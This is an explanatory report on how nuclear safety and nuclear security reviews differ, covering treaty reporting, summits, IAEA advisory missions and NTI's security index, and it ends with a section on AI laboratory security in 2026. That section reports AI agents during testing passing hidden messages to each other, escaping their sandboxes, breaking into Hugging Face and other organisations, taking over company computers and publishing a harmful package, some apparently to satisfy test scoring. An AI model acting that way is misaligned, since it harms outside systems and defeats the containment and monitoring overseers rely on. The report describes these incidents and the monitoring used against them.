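Lithuania has closed its only nuclear power plant and is dismantling it, but it still has to report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The summary report on the convention's April meeting gives the timetable. Lithuania submitted its report by the deadline of 1 September 2025. Other governments then had until 15 December to send written questions and comments, and Lithuania had until 16 March 2026 to reply. In its report, a government is expected to describe how it carries out each article and explain what it has done about problems that reviewers raised at earlier meetings.

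Governments prepare these reports in different ways. France's safety regulator coordinated the French report and sent it to the IAEA on 28 August 2025. *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the operators' body founded after Three Mile Island, as a co-author with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In Vienna the parties split into seven country groups, each mixing countries with large, small and no nuclear power programmes. The groups met for five days. Seventy-nine parties gave presentations, so each group heard two or three a day. Most presenters then took questions from the floor, and the group agreed by consensus on a review report for each country.

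Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, reports in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that other countries praised Lithuania's inspections and international cooperation, and that everyone at the review meeting agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. Regulators have good reason to report praise, and outsiders can't tell how hard the questions were because the discussion is confidential.

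The public summary gives the groups' findings only as totals. The groups identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, or fewer than one suggestion per country that presented. The summary also describes problems that many countries share, such as an ageing workforce, extreme weather and unreliable supply chains, but does not name the countries.

### Missing reports and unanswered questions

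Of the 98 parties, 87 attended the meeting and 85 submitted a report. Eleven of the reports were late, including the one from China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. None of the 13 parties that submitted no report has a nuclear power plant, and nine of them also missed the meeting.

Governments sent each other 5,481 written questions, or more than 60 per report. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. A third of the parties asked no written questions. Of these, only Mexico had a working nuclear power plant, so participation was weakest among the countries with the least to review.

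Bangladesh is a more worrying case because it was building its first nuclear power plant and did not answer the written questions it received. The only other parties that did not answer theirs were Lebanon and Tunisia, which have no plants. Bangladesh's delegates did give a presentation in Vienna, where the other members of its group could question them.

Only 12 parties, including France, had posted their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The American regulator published its report in May 2026, nine months after finishing it.

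The summary names the parties whose reports were late or missing, those that did not attend, and the three that did not answer the questions they received. It does not name any party for having a weak regulator or an unsafe plant. Parties to the Safety Convention therefore face public embarrassment mostly for procedural failures.

### Polite reviewers

Critics of the safety review can point to Japan, which had been through several rounds before the Fukushima accident exposed weaknesses in its regulator and choice of sites. The groups' procedures also encourage politeness. Each country belongs to the group that reviews it, and the group decides by consensus, so a government can presumably hold out against wording it dislikes. In the European stress tests, by contrast, the visiting team had the final say.

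The 2026 meeting had a difficult case in Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, the most endangered nuclear plant in Europe. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia for preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant. The summary records only that "one Contracting Party" could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote mentions that some parties disagreed about the plant. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had asked delegates at the opening to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere, and the meeting's president said that a non-political atmosphere would make consensus easier. The delegates reached consensus, but the published text contains very little about the plant.

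Grossi also defended the peer review, calling it indispensable, especially for countries starting nuclear power programmes. The best argument for this view is that governments have to report back on reviewers' suggestions. A government that received a suggestion in 2026 has to describe its response in its 2029 report, and officials who know this may deal with the problem sooner.

But repetition doesn't always work. The president of the 2026 meeting complained that a relatively high number of parties had only partly met their obligations in the review. The presidents of the two previous meetings had said much the same. The groups also applied different standards when they awarded good practices, despite checklists meant to ensure consistency.

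Nobody can say how much safer the reviews have made reactors. Almost every country with nuclear power belongs to the convention, so there is no good comparison group, and national regulators would probably have ordered many of the same improvements anyway. The parties asked for a survey on how effective the review process is, but it will focus on changes made in the latest cycle, so it may measure delegates' opinions of the new format more than any effect on plant safety.

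On this evidence, safety review puts mild pressure on the government under review and requires fairly little effort from it. The government can expect some dozens of written questions, less than half a day of discussion and perhaps one suggestion. This makes it harder to argue that governments refused a similar review for security because they feared harsh judgement. But they may accept safety review only because it is polite, and they could reasonably doubt that questions about armed guards would stay so gentle.

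### Thirty years between security reviews

The original Physical Protection Convention guaranteed one review, which took place in Vienna from 29 September to 1 October 1992, according to the IAEA (1992). A British minister's answer to Parliament confirms the 1992 date (Hansard 1992), although Neakrase dates the review to 1997.

Expectations for the conference were low. When asked beforehand whether it would propose amendments, the British government said it saw no need for changes (Hansard, *Nuclear materials protection*). It aimed to maintain existing standards and urge more countries to join. The parties judged the convention adequate and asked for more work on international guidance. Case Lackner (2024), in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, regards such guidance work as a way to strengthen the treaty without amending it.

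A majority of parties could have called another security review from 1997 onwards. Instead, governments negotiated the Amendment from 1999 to 2005, and the next review was not held until after the Amendment had entered into force. The Safety Convention took effect in 1996, four years after the first security review. Its parties completed their tenth review cycle in 2026, although they had merged the eighth and ninth meetings.

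### How governments prepared for 2022

Well before they met, governments decided not to discuss how each country protects its material, although the review of implementation that Article 16 requires could have included some discussion of this.

Preparations for the security treaty's review began with an informal meeting in December 2018. More than 100 experts from over 70 countries then met twice in 2019. The chairmen's account of those meetings, in the IAEA's *Report of the Meetings of the Preparatory Committee* (2022), states that the review should not be considered "a peer review or an assessment of each Party". Governments could choose to describe their own arrangements in general terms, with due regard for confidentiality. Some experts suggested that the review also use an anonymised collection of good practices from the IAEA's advisory missions and trends from its database of thefts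 and trafficking.

The experts also discussed the one report that the treaty requires, on each party's laws and regulations. By the end of January 2020, only 43 of the 123 parties to the Amendment (35%) had submitted theirs, whereas 87% of Safety Convention parties submitted a much more demanding report for 2026. The comparison is rough, because many parties to the security treaty have little or no nuclear material and may have seen no reason to hurry. But secrecy can't explain the difference, since governments publish most of their laws. Unlike the safety report, the report on security laws has no fixed deadline and no meeting at which other governments would notice that it was missing.

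In July 2019 France circulated a possible table of contents for a "national report" on security. It covered licensing, inspections, enforcement, the independence and resources of the authorities, evaluation of the threat, and emergency plans. Under international cooperation, France added "international Peer reviews", followed by two question marks. In 2005 it had told the amendment conference that security could not have provisions like those in the safety conventions. The 2019 outline shows that a government with nuclear weapons could at least imagine a report on security that did not disclose where guards were posted.

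The experts treated the outline as voluntary and agreed that nobody would assess what governments submitted. Some still warned against creating "a level of reporting like that pursuant to the Convention on Nuclear Safety". An American outline for national statements, also voluntary, received wide support.

Much of the remaining preparation concerned procedure. Governments argued over whether countries that had joined only the original treaty could take part fully, and eventually admitted those countries as observers. They also rejected parallel sessions like the safety meeting's country groups because small delegations could not have attended them all, not because of secrecy. The IAEA had included the conference in its budget without assigning any money to it, so donations paid for most of it.

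### The 2022 conference

The pandemic delayed the conference from 2021 to 28 March 2022, about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both attended. The IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022) lists 106 of the Amendment's 129 parties as present, so turnout was only a little lower than at the safety meeting.

| | Safety meeting, 2026 | Security conference, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
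| Length | Two weeks | Five days |
| Parties present | 87 of 98 | 106 of 129 |
| National accounts | 85 written reports | 76 spoken statements |
| Written questions | 5,481 | No procedure for them |
| Main discussion | Seven country groups | Four topical sessions for all parties |
| Findings on each country | A review report for each country discussed | None |
| Public record | Summary, and most national reports later | Outcome document |

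Planners had expected each national statement to last five to seven minutes. The statements are not publicly available, according to the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. The topical sessions followed the structure of the treaty, covering physical protection, international cooperation, criminal law, and finally national laws and the remaining articles. The IAEA's *Programme Overview* (2022) shows a single three-hour morning session for both physical protection and international cooperation. With about a hundred delegations attending, few could have said much about their physical protection, even if willing. Non-governmental organisations had their own session but could not attend the topical ones.

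The parties adopted the outcome document by consensus. In it, they found the amended convention adequate and urged governments to submit their laws. They also encouraged countries to invite IAEA advisory missions and share the good practices those missions identified, while protecting confidential information. The document contains no finding about how well any country protects its material.

Consensus also made the text vaguer. In 2019 some experts listed specific technologies that could affect physical protection, including drones, artificial intelligence, 3D printing and biometrics. The outcome document refers only to "technological developments in general". Case Lackner criticises it for dealing only fleetingly with changes that are already affecting the threat, and points out that some governments aren't equipped to study them alone.

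It was fairly predictable that the treaty would be judged adequate. Case Lackner recalls that most parties had little interest in another amendment, partly because many countries had yet to accept the last one. The experts in 2019 had noted that a gap in the treaty could be addressed by means other than amendment. They disagreed about whether adequacy was a yes-or-no question. Most accepted that each government would reach its own conclusion, though some wanted governments to give their reasons.

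Still, a majority of the parties asked the IAEA to hold another conference within six years, a step the treaty did not guarantee. The United States had sent the agency a joint proposal for this on 24 March, four days before the conference opened, so the request didn't depend on how the discussions went. Governments that had refused to fix a regular cycle in 2005 were now willing to arrange the next meeting, but any later conference would need a new request.

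### The failed declaration of 2024 and preparations for 2027

The IAEA also holds large conferences on nuclear security open to all its members, whether or not they have joined the convention. At the 2024 conference, governments failed to reach consensus on a ministerial declaration, and the co-presidents issued their own statement. Neakrase reports the failure but doesn't explain it, so we can't treat it as evidence that governments were rejecting closer review. Smaller groups did agree on two joint statements, one on the role of security in expanding nuclear energy and the other on advanced nuclear technologies.

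Failing to agree on a text damages a security conference more than a safety review, because a security conference produces few other documents that governments can use afterwards. If delegates at the April 2026 safety review had not agreed on a summary, their governments would still have exchanged 85 reports and more than 5,000 answers. Neakrase advises the parties to decide in advance what they will do if they do not reach consensus in 2027.

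The parties scheduled a preparatory committee for 30 September to 2 October 2026, about six months before the conference of 5–9 April 2027. For the first conference, they had originally planned a one-year gap.

The parties can prepare in less time than before if they don't reopen old arguments. In 2025, Neakrase urged them to keep the 2022 rules and list of participants and to start from the earlier outcome document, which would leave more of the preparation for substance. She proposed a session on how the threat has changed, with public and private parts, and another exercise in which delegates discuss a fictional scenario. Such an exercise lets officials talk about weaknesses without admitting to their own.

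### What supporters of security review ask for

Neakrase works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for stronger nuclear security, and Case Lackner works for a non-proliferation centre in Vienna. Both want regular conferences and more discussion of how countries apply the treaty, but neither asks for a formal assessment of individual countries.

Neakrase writes that a review of implementation "should not be a formal reporting or assessment exercise". She wants governments to voluntarily share their progress, difficulties and lessons from security incidents. Her most ambitious proposal is that the parties to the security convention make their review conferences regular, as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty decided to do in 1995. Each security conference would set the date of the next. The parties could do this without amending the convention.

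Case Lackner would copy the safety meetings' use of smaller discussion groups. She prefers regional groups because neighbours often share problems and take more interest in each other's policies, but organisers would have to stress that the groups were not reviewing any individual state. She also warns that regular conferences need money from the IAEA's ordinary budget, and that some members will fear losing technical assistance to pay for them. Holding the conferences less often might reduce the cost.

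Case Lackner also points to the meetings held every year since 2015 at the IAEA, where the officials whom governments name as contacts under the convention discuss how their countries carry it out. These meetings are more frequent than the safety reviews, and they include countries that have joined only the original treaty. The officials are usually more junior than those who attend a review conference, and their discussions had no formal link to the 2022 conference. She wants the IAEA to explore using the meetings as a source for the next one. Governments evidently accept some regular discussion of security, at least when it is between specialists and doesn't commit anyone to a report.

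The supporters' caution may be tactical, since a proposal for country assessments could deter governments that have not yet joined the Amendment, and a few determined opponents could block the outcome document. They may also believe that officials speak more freely when nobody is assessing them, which is plausible for a subject where frankness can be dangerous. The arrangements they recommend would give security a regular meeting without the exchange that makes the safety review useful. A government could attend every conference and give a favorable seven-minute statement about its own security without having to answer questions.

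## What summits, advisory missions and rankings added without a treaty

Governments that refused to accept a treaty duty to report on nuclear security did more when they could choose the terms. In the 2010s many gave up bomb material, invited foreign reviewers and signed joint promises on subjects they had kept out of the 2005 Amendment. These voluntary steps help show what they had objected to in the treaty talks.

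### Four summits and no new treaty

In April 2009, US President Barack Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington a year later. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that more than 50 heads of government took part.

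Summit leaders issued communiqués by consensus, but nothing they agreed was legally binding. Individual governments also made their own pledges. From 2012, groups of governments signed joint statements, known as "gift baskets", that went beyond the communiqués. A government could decline to sign a joint statement but couldn't block it. Neakrase counts 11 of these statements, on subjects such as transport, insider threats and reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA later circulated several of them so that more countries could join.

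The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, credits the summits with avoiding the "paralysis" of international organisations by recruiting capable partners who could act quickly. A new treaty would have needed long negotiations and then ratification. In 2014, the 2005 Amendment still had too few ratifications to take effect, so a second treaty would almost certainly have come too late for a four-year goal. The leaders instead pressed more states to ratify the Amendment, and Neakrase partly credits the summits for its entry into force in 2016.

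Fifteen countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years. Pledges to eliminate material avoided the problem of secrecy, because a government could show that it had kept its promise without revealing its security measures. Once the Czech Republic had given up the last of its highly enriched uranium, other governments no longer needed to know how well it protected the material. But countries with large nuclear programmes did not intend to give up theirs. France alone has added 32,900 kilograms of civilian plutonium since 2020, according to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026).

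Progress slowed when the leaders stopped meeting. Only two more countries have eliminated their material since 2016, and a group of senior officials meant to carry on the work became dormant during the pandemic. The summits had also invited only some countries, and the Stanley Foundation's *Preventing Weak Links in Nuclear Security* (2014) warned that IAEA members left out might resent the agency taking over an agenda they had not helped to set.

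### What subscribers to INFCIRC/869 promise

At the 2014 summit the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States announced a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security, and 35 governments, two-thirds of those taking part, signed it. The IAEA circulated it that October as INFCIRC/869.

*The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* (Herbach, 2014) sets out the initiative's text. Subscribers accept the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security and promise to "meet the intent" of its recommendations, including INFCIRC/225. They will assess their own arrangements, host peer reviews "periodically", act on the reviewers' recommendations and ensure that the people responsible for security are demonstrably competent. They also intend to take at least one further step from a list, such as lending experts for missions to other countries or paying into the IAEA's nuclear security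 fund.

In 2001 experts ruled out a treaty duty to accept peer review, or even to give INFCIRC/225 "due consideration". Thirteen years later, 35 governments promised both. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) lists Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom among them. These five had called a stronger treaty "inopportune" in 1999. The governments evidently accepted foreign reviewers and international recommendations as long as neither became a legal duty. The terrorist attacks in between may have changed some minds too, but the governments did not turn their new promises into law.

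The wording also made the promises easier to accept. Herbach points out that nobody monitors the subscribers, so a government could claim to have met the intent of the recommendations just by judging its own arrangements good enough. He thinks the promise to host peer reviews is among the easiest to check. Eight of the original subscribers had not joined the 2005 Amendment, which suggests that some governments found it easier to sign a demanding political statement than to ratify a fairly undemanding treaty.

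Jordan subscribed to the joint statement in November 2015, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, and Switzerland followed in 2020, bringing the total to at least 37. In 2014, Herbach named China, India, Pakistan and Russia as the nuclear-armed states that had not joined. None of them appears on the IAEA's web page for the document, but the page also omits Jordan, so it doesn't reliably show who has joined since.

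Israel has one of the most secretive nuclear weapons programmes, but it subscribed in 2014. In 2026 NTI found that Israel had no regulation requiring nuclear facilities to keep inventory records. NTI works from public information, so Israel may have unpublished rules. Either way, other governments can't tell from its subscription how well it protects its material.

### The proposed framework convention

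Some specialists thought voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run. In October 2013 the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group met in Virginia to discuss topics including draft articles for a framework convention on nuclear security. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves much of the detail to later agreements, as the United Nations climate convention does.

The Stanley Foundation, which organised the meeting, summarised the group's argument that existing law was a patchwork without specific standards, performance requirements or systematic review. In the group's view, a new convention would define nuclear security, fill the gaps between the treaties and channel help to countries that wanted to meet its standards but couldn't. It would add to the existing treaties without replacing them, and governments could update it as threats changed.

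A regular conference of the parties would also give governments somewhere to discuss nuclear security once the summits ended. The experts wanted this political forum to be separate from the IAEA because they considered the main obstacles political rather than technical, and some countries were very cautious about giving the agency too much power.

Advocates of a system of accountability and more peer review for nuclear security could cite some support from leaders in office. Julia Gillard, then Australia's prime minister, endorsed both at the Seoul summit, and Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, called peer review a "no-brainer". But many of the other supporters they named were former officials, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, who no longer had to commit a government to anything.

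One objection to a framework convention is that it would have needed the consent of many of the governments that had kept reporting and peer review out of the Amendment. Its drafters could have left those subjects for later, but the first text might then have been as general as the Amendment's principles. If they had included them, the countries that most needed reviewing could have stayed out.

The timing was also poor, because the Amendment was not yet in force. Herbach warned that even INFCIRC/869 should not distract governments from ratifying existing treaties, and this warning applies even more to a new treaty. But he also thought comprehensive law should remain the goal, because states can be held to account only for legally binding obligations.

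In March 2014, Bunn and Harrell suggested a less ambitious route, in which a group of committed countries would promise to meet high, specific standards, find ways to show one another that they were doing so, and invite others to join. INFCIRC/869 took the same general approach but left out the specific standards and the means of showing compliance. No framework convention has followed.

### Advisory missions

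When the IAEA sends a physical protection mission, the host government decides what the team will examine and can reject individual reviewers. According to the Stanley Foundation, in 2014 the agency could carry out about ten missions a year, at roughly €50,000 each.

Governments have asked for fewer advisory missions than that. The most in any year was six, according to NTI's *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building* (2023). None took place in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Finland hosted the only one in 2022. Five countries planned missions for 2023: Bangladesh, Kuwait, the Netherlands, Romania and Switzerland.

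Forty-seven countries and Taiwan have nuclear facilities, so five missions a year would be just enough to visit each once a decade, the interval that the European Union's security experts suggested in 2012. A mission costs €50,000, very little compared with fences and guards. Neither price nor the agency's capacity can explain why some countries with large stocks go without one.

The missions don't go to each country in turn. Some go to countries that have already had one, such as the United States, which completed a mission in March 2024 (NTI 2024), more than ten years after its first. Others go to countries with little to protect, such as Kuwait, which has no nuclear power plant.

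Few outsiders learn what the reviewers find. The Netherlands was the first country to publicly discuss the non-sensitive parts of its mission. Some of the experts who met in Virginia thought this secrecy would keep the missions from building much international confidence, because other countries couldn't learn from the results. They proposed that the IAEA offer missions to governments instead of waiting for requests. A government that didn't want one would then have to decline, which might be more embarrassing than never asking.

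### What experts disclosed in 1997

The 1997 conferences at Stanford University and the IAEA were an early test of how much countries would disclose voluntarily. In George Bunn's comparison of 19 countries, experts from 12 described the threats they perceived. Ten mentioned terrorists trying to acquire nuclear material, five mentioned ordinary theft and five mentioned sabotage. Only the experts from Russia and the United States mentioned all three.

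Twelve countries also provided some information on inspections and tests. Ten countries reported routine inspections, and four said foreign experts had reviewed their arrangements. Only France and the United States said they required unannounced inspections or tests by outsiders. The experts who spoke had no standard questionnaire and may have chosen other subjects, so their silence did not always mean that the information was secret.

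Some of the disclosures were surprisingly frank. A Japanese expert said his country had adopted "no specific measures" against insiders, who are responsible for most known thefts of bomb material. Another explained that a homogeneous society, economic stability and a good police force kept crime low in Japan, and that family registers made it easier to confirm who people were. This information could have helped a potential thief, but it also let foreign colleagues see that Japan was relying on its social order where Russia and the United States relied on security measures.

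Japan's rules later became stricter. In 1999 one of its experts said that new IAEA recommendations might lead to changes, and in 2005 Japan began to require operators to defend against a specified threat. By 2026, of the eight countries with working reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, only Japan required programmes to teach staff about insider threats. Nobody knows whether the frankness of 1997 contributed to these changes, but it didn't prevent them and led to no known theft.

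### The Nuclear Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published its latest Nuclear Security Index on 15 September 2026 (NTI (2026)). NTI uses public information to score countries from 0 to 100. The main ranking covers the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material and combines five categories: the amount of material and number of sites, security measures, support for international norms, domestic laws and institutions, and risks such as corruption and armed conflict. When NTI changes the method, it recalculates earlier scores to keep editions comparable.

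Australia came first in the 2026 index with 92 points, followed by Canada and Switzerland with 91. The United Kingdom scored 82, France 69, China 65, Pakistan and Russia 47 each, and India 37. North Korea came last with 25. The United States, which started the summits, shows how quickly a government can reverse voluntary progress. Its score fell ten points to 66, the largest drop between editions in the index's history. NTI attributes the decline partly to three executive orders in 2025 that, in its view, weakened the independence of the American nuclear regulator.

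The index measures the conditions for good security better than it measures security itself. A country can lose points for having a lot of material, many sites or an unstable political situation, even if its guards are excellent. The United States now scores lower than Belarus, which has 70 points, but American vaults are not necessarily easier to break into.

It also can't show whether published rules work. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 12 require both realistic tests against the expected threat and regular force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to defeat the guards. Researchers can confirm from a regulation that these exercises are required, but they can't learn from it whether the guards won.

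The most relevant measure of transparency is the International Assurances indicator, which covers steps such as hosting peer reviews. In 2023 the average score among countries with nuclear facilities was "very low" and had fallen for the first time. Scores fell in 21 countries and rose in only seven. Among countries with weapons-usable material, NTI found that scores fell in 11 and rose only in Belarus and the United Kingdom, because they hosted peer reviews.

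The 2026 edition reports that only four of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material (Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom) had published yearly figures for their highly enriched uranium over the previous decade. A thief could learn almost nothing about any particular building from a national total. Other governments could learn something about a weapons programme, which may be why most nuclear-armed states don't publish one, although France and the United Kingdom do.

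Governments comply better when a disclosure is compulsory and easy. By 2026, 41 of the 46 parties to the Amendment that had nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material had sent the IAEA the required report on their laws. India was among the five that had not.

Secretive countries may be better protected than their scores suggest. Before publishing the 2023 edition, the researchers asked governments to check the data, and 26 of 49 took part, according to NTI (2023). A government that keeps its rules secret and ignores the questionnaire may get no credit for rules it has. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a country could earn a high score for excellent regulations that its guards ignore.

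### What changes national rules

In the 2012 survey, Bunn and Harrell asked nuclear security experts in 18 countries what had caused changes in national rules over the previous 15 years. The experts rated each cause from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (the dominant cause).

| Cause of change | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Incidents in other countries | 3.4 |
| Incidents at home | 2.4 |
| Results of security reviews | 2.4 |
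| IAEA recommendations | 2.4 |
| International legal obligations | 1.9 |
| Other events that changed views of the threat | 1.9 |
| Help from other states | 1.6 |
| Pressure from legislature, press or public | 1.6 |
| Individual policymakers' decisions | 1.5 |
| Recommendations from other states | 1.4 |
| Demands from a nuclear supplier | 1.4 |

Respondents often mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, which explains much of the top rating. India's expert was an exception, because India had suffered sophisticated terrorist attacks before then.

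The experts rated the IAEA's advice, which binds almost nobody, above legal obligations. This suggests that detailed recommendations can change national rules without a more exact treaty, at least in countries that want advice. Experts from seven countries called IAEA recommendations a dominant cause of change, while the American experts rated them zero. But the ratings don't show that a more exact treaty would have achieved little. Bunn and Harrell think legal obligations rated lower probably because the existing treaties are so vague that governments rarely have to change much to comply. The Amendment was also still four years from entering into force, so there was little treaty law on domestic security to obey.

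All but four respondents to Bunn and Harrell's survey said that their country's rules had become much more stringent. This probably overstates progress worldwide. Bunn and Harrell approached experts in 26 countries with nuclear weapons or enough material to need the strictest protection, but experts in ten of those countries, including Israel, North Korea and South Africa, did not take part. They suspect that experts from countries that had made progress were more willing to answer.

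Even well-placed experts made mistakes about which reviews had taken place. Two of the three Russians and the German said that their countries had hosted no foreign security reviews, although American experts had visited both countries. An American reported an IAEA mission that had not yet happened. Because these experts could be wrong about such basic facts, their opinions on why a policy changed are worth treating with some caution.

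Countries with similar rules can also protect their sites differently. Most respondents said their countries required operators to defend against threats at least comparable to those in the published American standard. But at least two of these countries had no armed guards at their nuclear sites and relied on forces arriving from elsewhere. In American exercises, mock attackers often reached their target within a few minutes, before outside help could have arrived.

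### Does partial disclosure undermine the case for secrecy?

Voluntary disclosure is good evidence that some details of nuclear security need not stay secret. The United States publishes a general description of the attackers that its most sensitive civilian sites must be able to defeat, and the 2012 survey found that some other governments are also fairly open.

However, some countries may not be able to safely publish as much as the most open ones do. Describing strong defences in general terms gives little away and may even deter thieves, but describing weak ones might attract them. The countries that volunteer are therefore likely to be those for which disclosure is safest, and their experience can't show what would happen if the others had to follow. The lack of a known attack based on published information is also weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because attacks on nuclear sites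 are rare.

Bunn and Harrell suggested that governments publish the share of their sites that do well in security tests. Foreigners would then learn something about actual performance, which they can't learn from a list of regulations. A country with dozens of sites could do this without revealing which ones had failed, but a country with only one would reveal whether that site was secure. Most of the countries that didn't take part in the survey had just one site with a modest stock of highly enriched uranium. A confidential visit makes more sense for them than a published result.

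Many governments still share less than they safely could. India, for instance, has several nuclear sites but had not sent the IAEA even the required account of its laws. Exchanging information "while respecting confidentiality" was only one of the options that subscribers to INFCIRC/869 could choose. A treaty requiring governments to publish basic facts and accept confidential visits would have added little to what some were already doing, but no government bound by it would have been free to stop.

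## Who oversees the security of AI laboratories in 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body inspects security at the companies that train the most advanced AI models or sets binding worldwide rules for it. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly American and largely choose their own security measures. Laws in the European Union and California partly cover security at AI companies, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The main bills in the US Congress have not passed.

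### Stolen weights and escaped agents

A trained AI model consists largely of a set of numbers called its weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The thief might be a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or an employee. Copying leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may not notice the theft, and it has no practical way to reverse it.

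A laboratory can also lose control of what a model does even if nobody steals it. Developers train and test models as agents, which run programs and take other actions on a computer to complete a task. They put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep its actions from affecting other systems. An agent that gets out may break into other people's systems without being told to.

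Protection against theft depends mainly on limiting who can reach a model's weights and detecting attempts to copy them. A laboratory contains agents by cutting their internet access, monitoring what they do and keeping a way to stop them quickly. The two problems overlap, because an agent that took over a laboratory's computers might be able to copy the weights or help a thief do so.

### RAND's five security levels

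The most widely used scale for protection against theft comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to which attackers a laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
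| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They also recommended preliminary security benchmarks for each level. But because RAND defines the levels by type of attacker, a laboratory that meets every SL5 benchmark still can't be sure it would stop a determined state.

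Later work has filled in parts of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a standard for the highest level. Two months later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied five similar levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that there was still no data-centre standard specific to AI. Ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle the volume of data in an AI data centre, and halting work to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

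None of these scales measures how well a laboratory contains its own agents. A company could protect its weights from criminals and still let an agent reach the internet during a test.

### What the laboratories say about their own security

Current best practice at the leading laboratories falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force expects that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. It wants American laboratories to be able to reach that level within three to six months of deciding to. The task force was founded to promote SL5, so it has some reason to stress the shortfall, but Nevo, RAND's lead author, seems to agree that the companies need help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get them there.

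It is harder to find out which lower level each company has reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave only a personal estimate because this was "not publicly stated anywhere". Companies more often describe their security measures than state their level. OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, break-in tests by its own staff and outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws. A reader can't tell from this list which attackers the measures would stop.

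Anthropic has been more specific about whom it is trying to stop. In May 2025 it announced stronger protection of its model weights, under a standard aimed at criminal groups, most insiders and untargeted state hacking. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but the recommendation doesn't show what level of security Google has achieved.

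Companies also largely make their own decisions about safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

The best-known failures of 2026 involved agents rather than stolen weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes research models that the company was training in May and June and did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave each other messages through an internal OpenAI software service, then used the same service to reach the internet.

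An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance. They closed some of the gaps, and the company resumed testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full abilities.

Agents that were stuck on the test looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Some agents objected to the attack in their written reasoning and refused to take part, but enough others continued for it to succeed. Most already had the answer they needed and attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring required more.

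Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility two days later. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It disclosed the missed signs from May only in its longer account of 26 August. That day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, so outsiders did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. However, OpenAI had agreed to work with them and could presumably have declined.

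OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring, in which AI systems check agents' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It hadn't been running that monitoring on these tests. The estimate may be somewhat too favorable, because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident.

Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (IANS, *Anthropic discloses AI testing security lapse as Claude accessed real-world systems*, 2026). An outside company that helped run the tests had left the internet connection on by mistake. The models had been told there was no internet access, so they treated the real systems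 they found as part of the exercise.

One Claude model reached a working database. Another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic said that none of the models had deliberately escaped or tried to copy itself elsewhere. The company's newest research model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, but an older one carried on.

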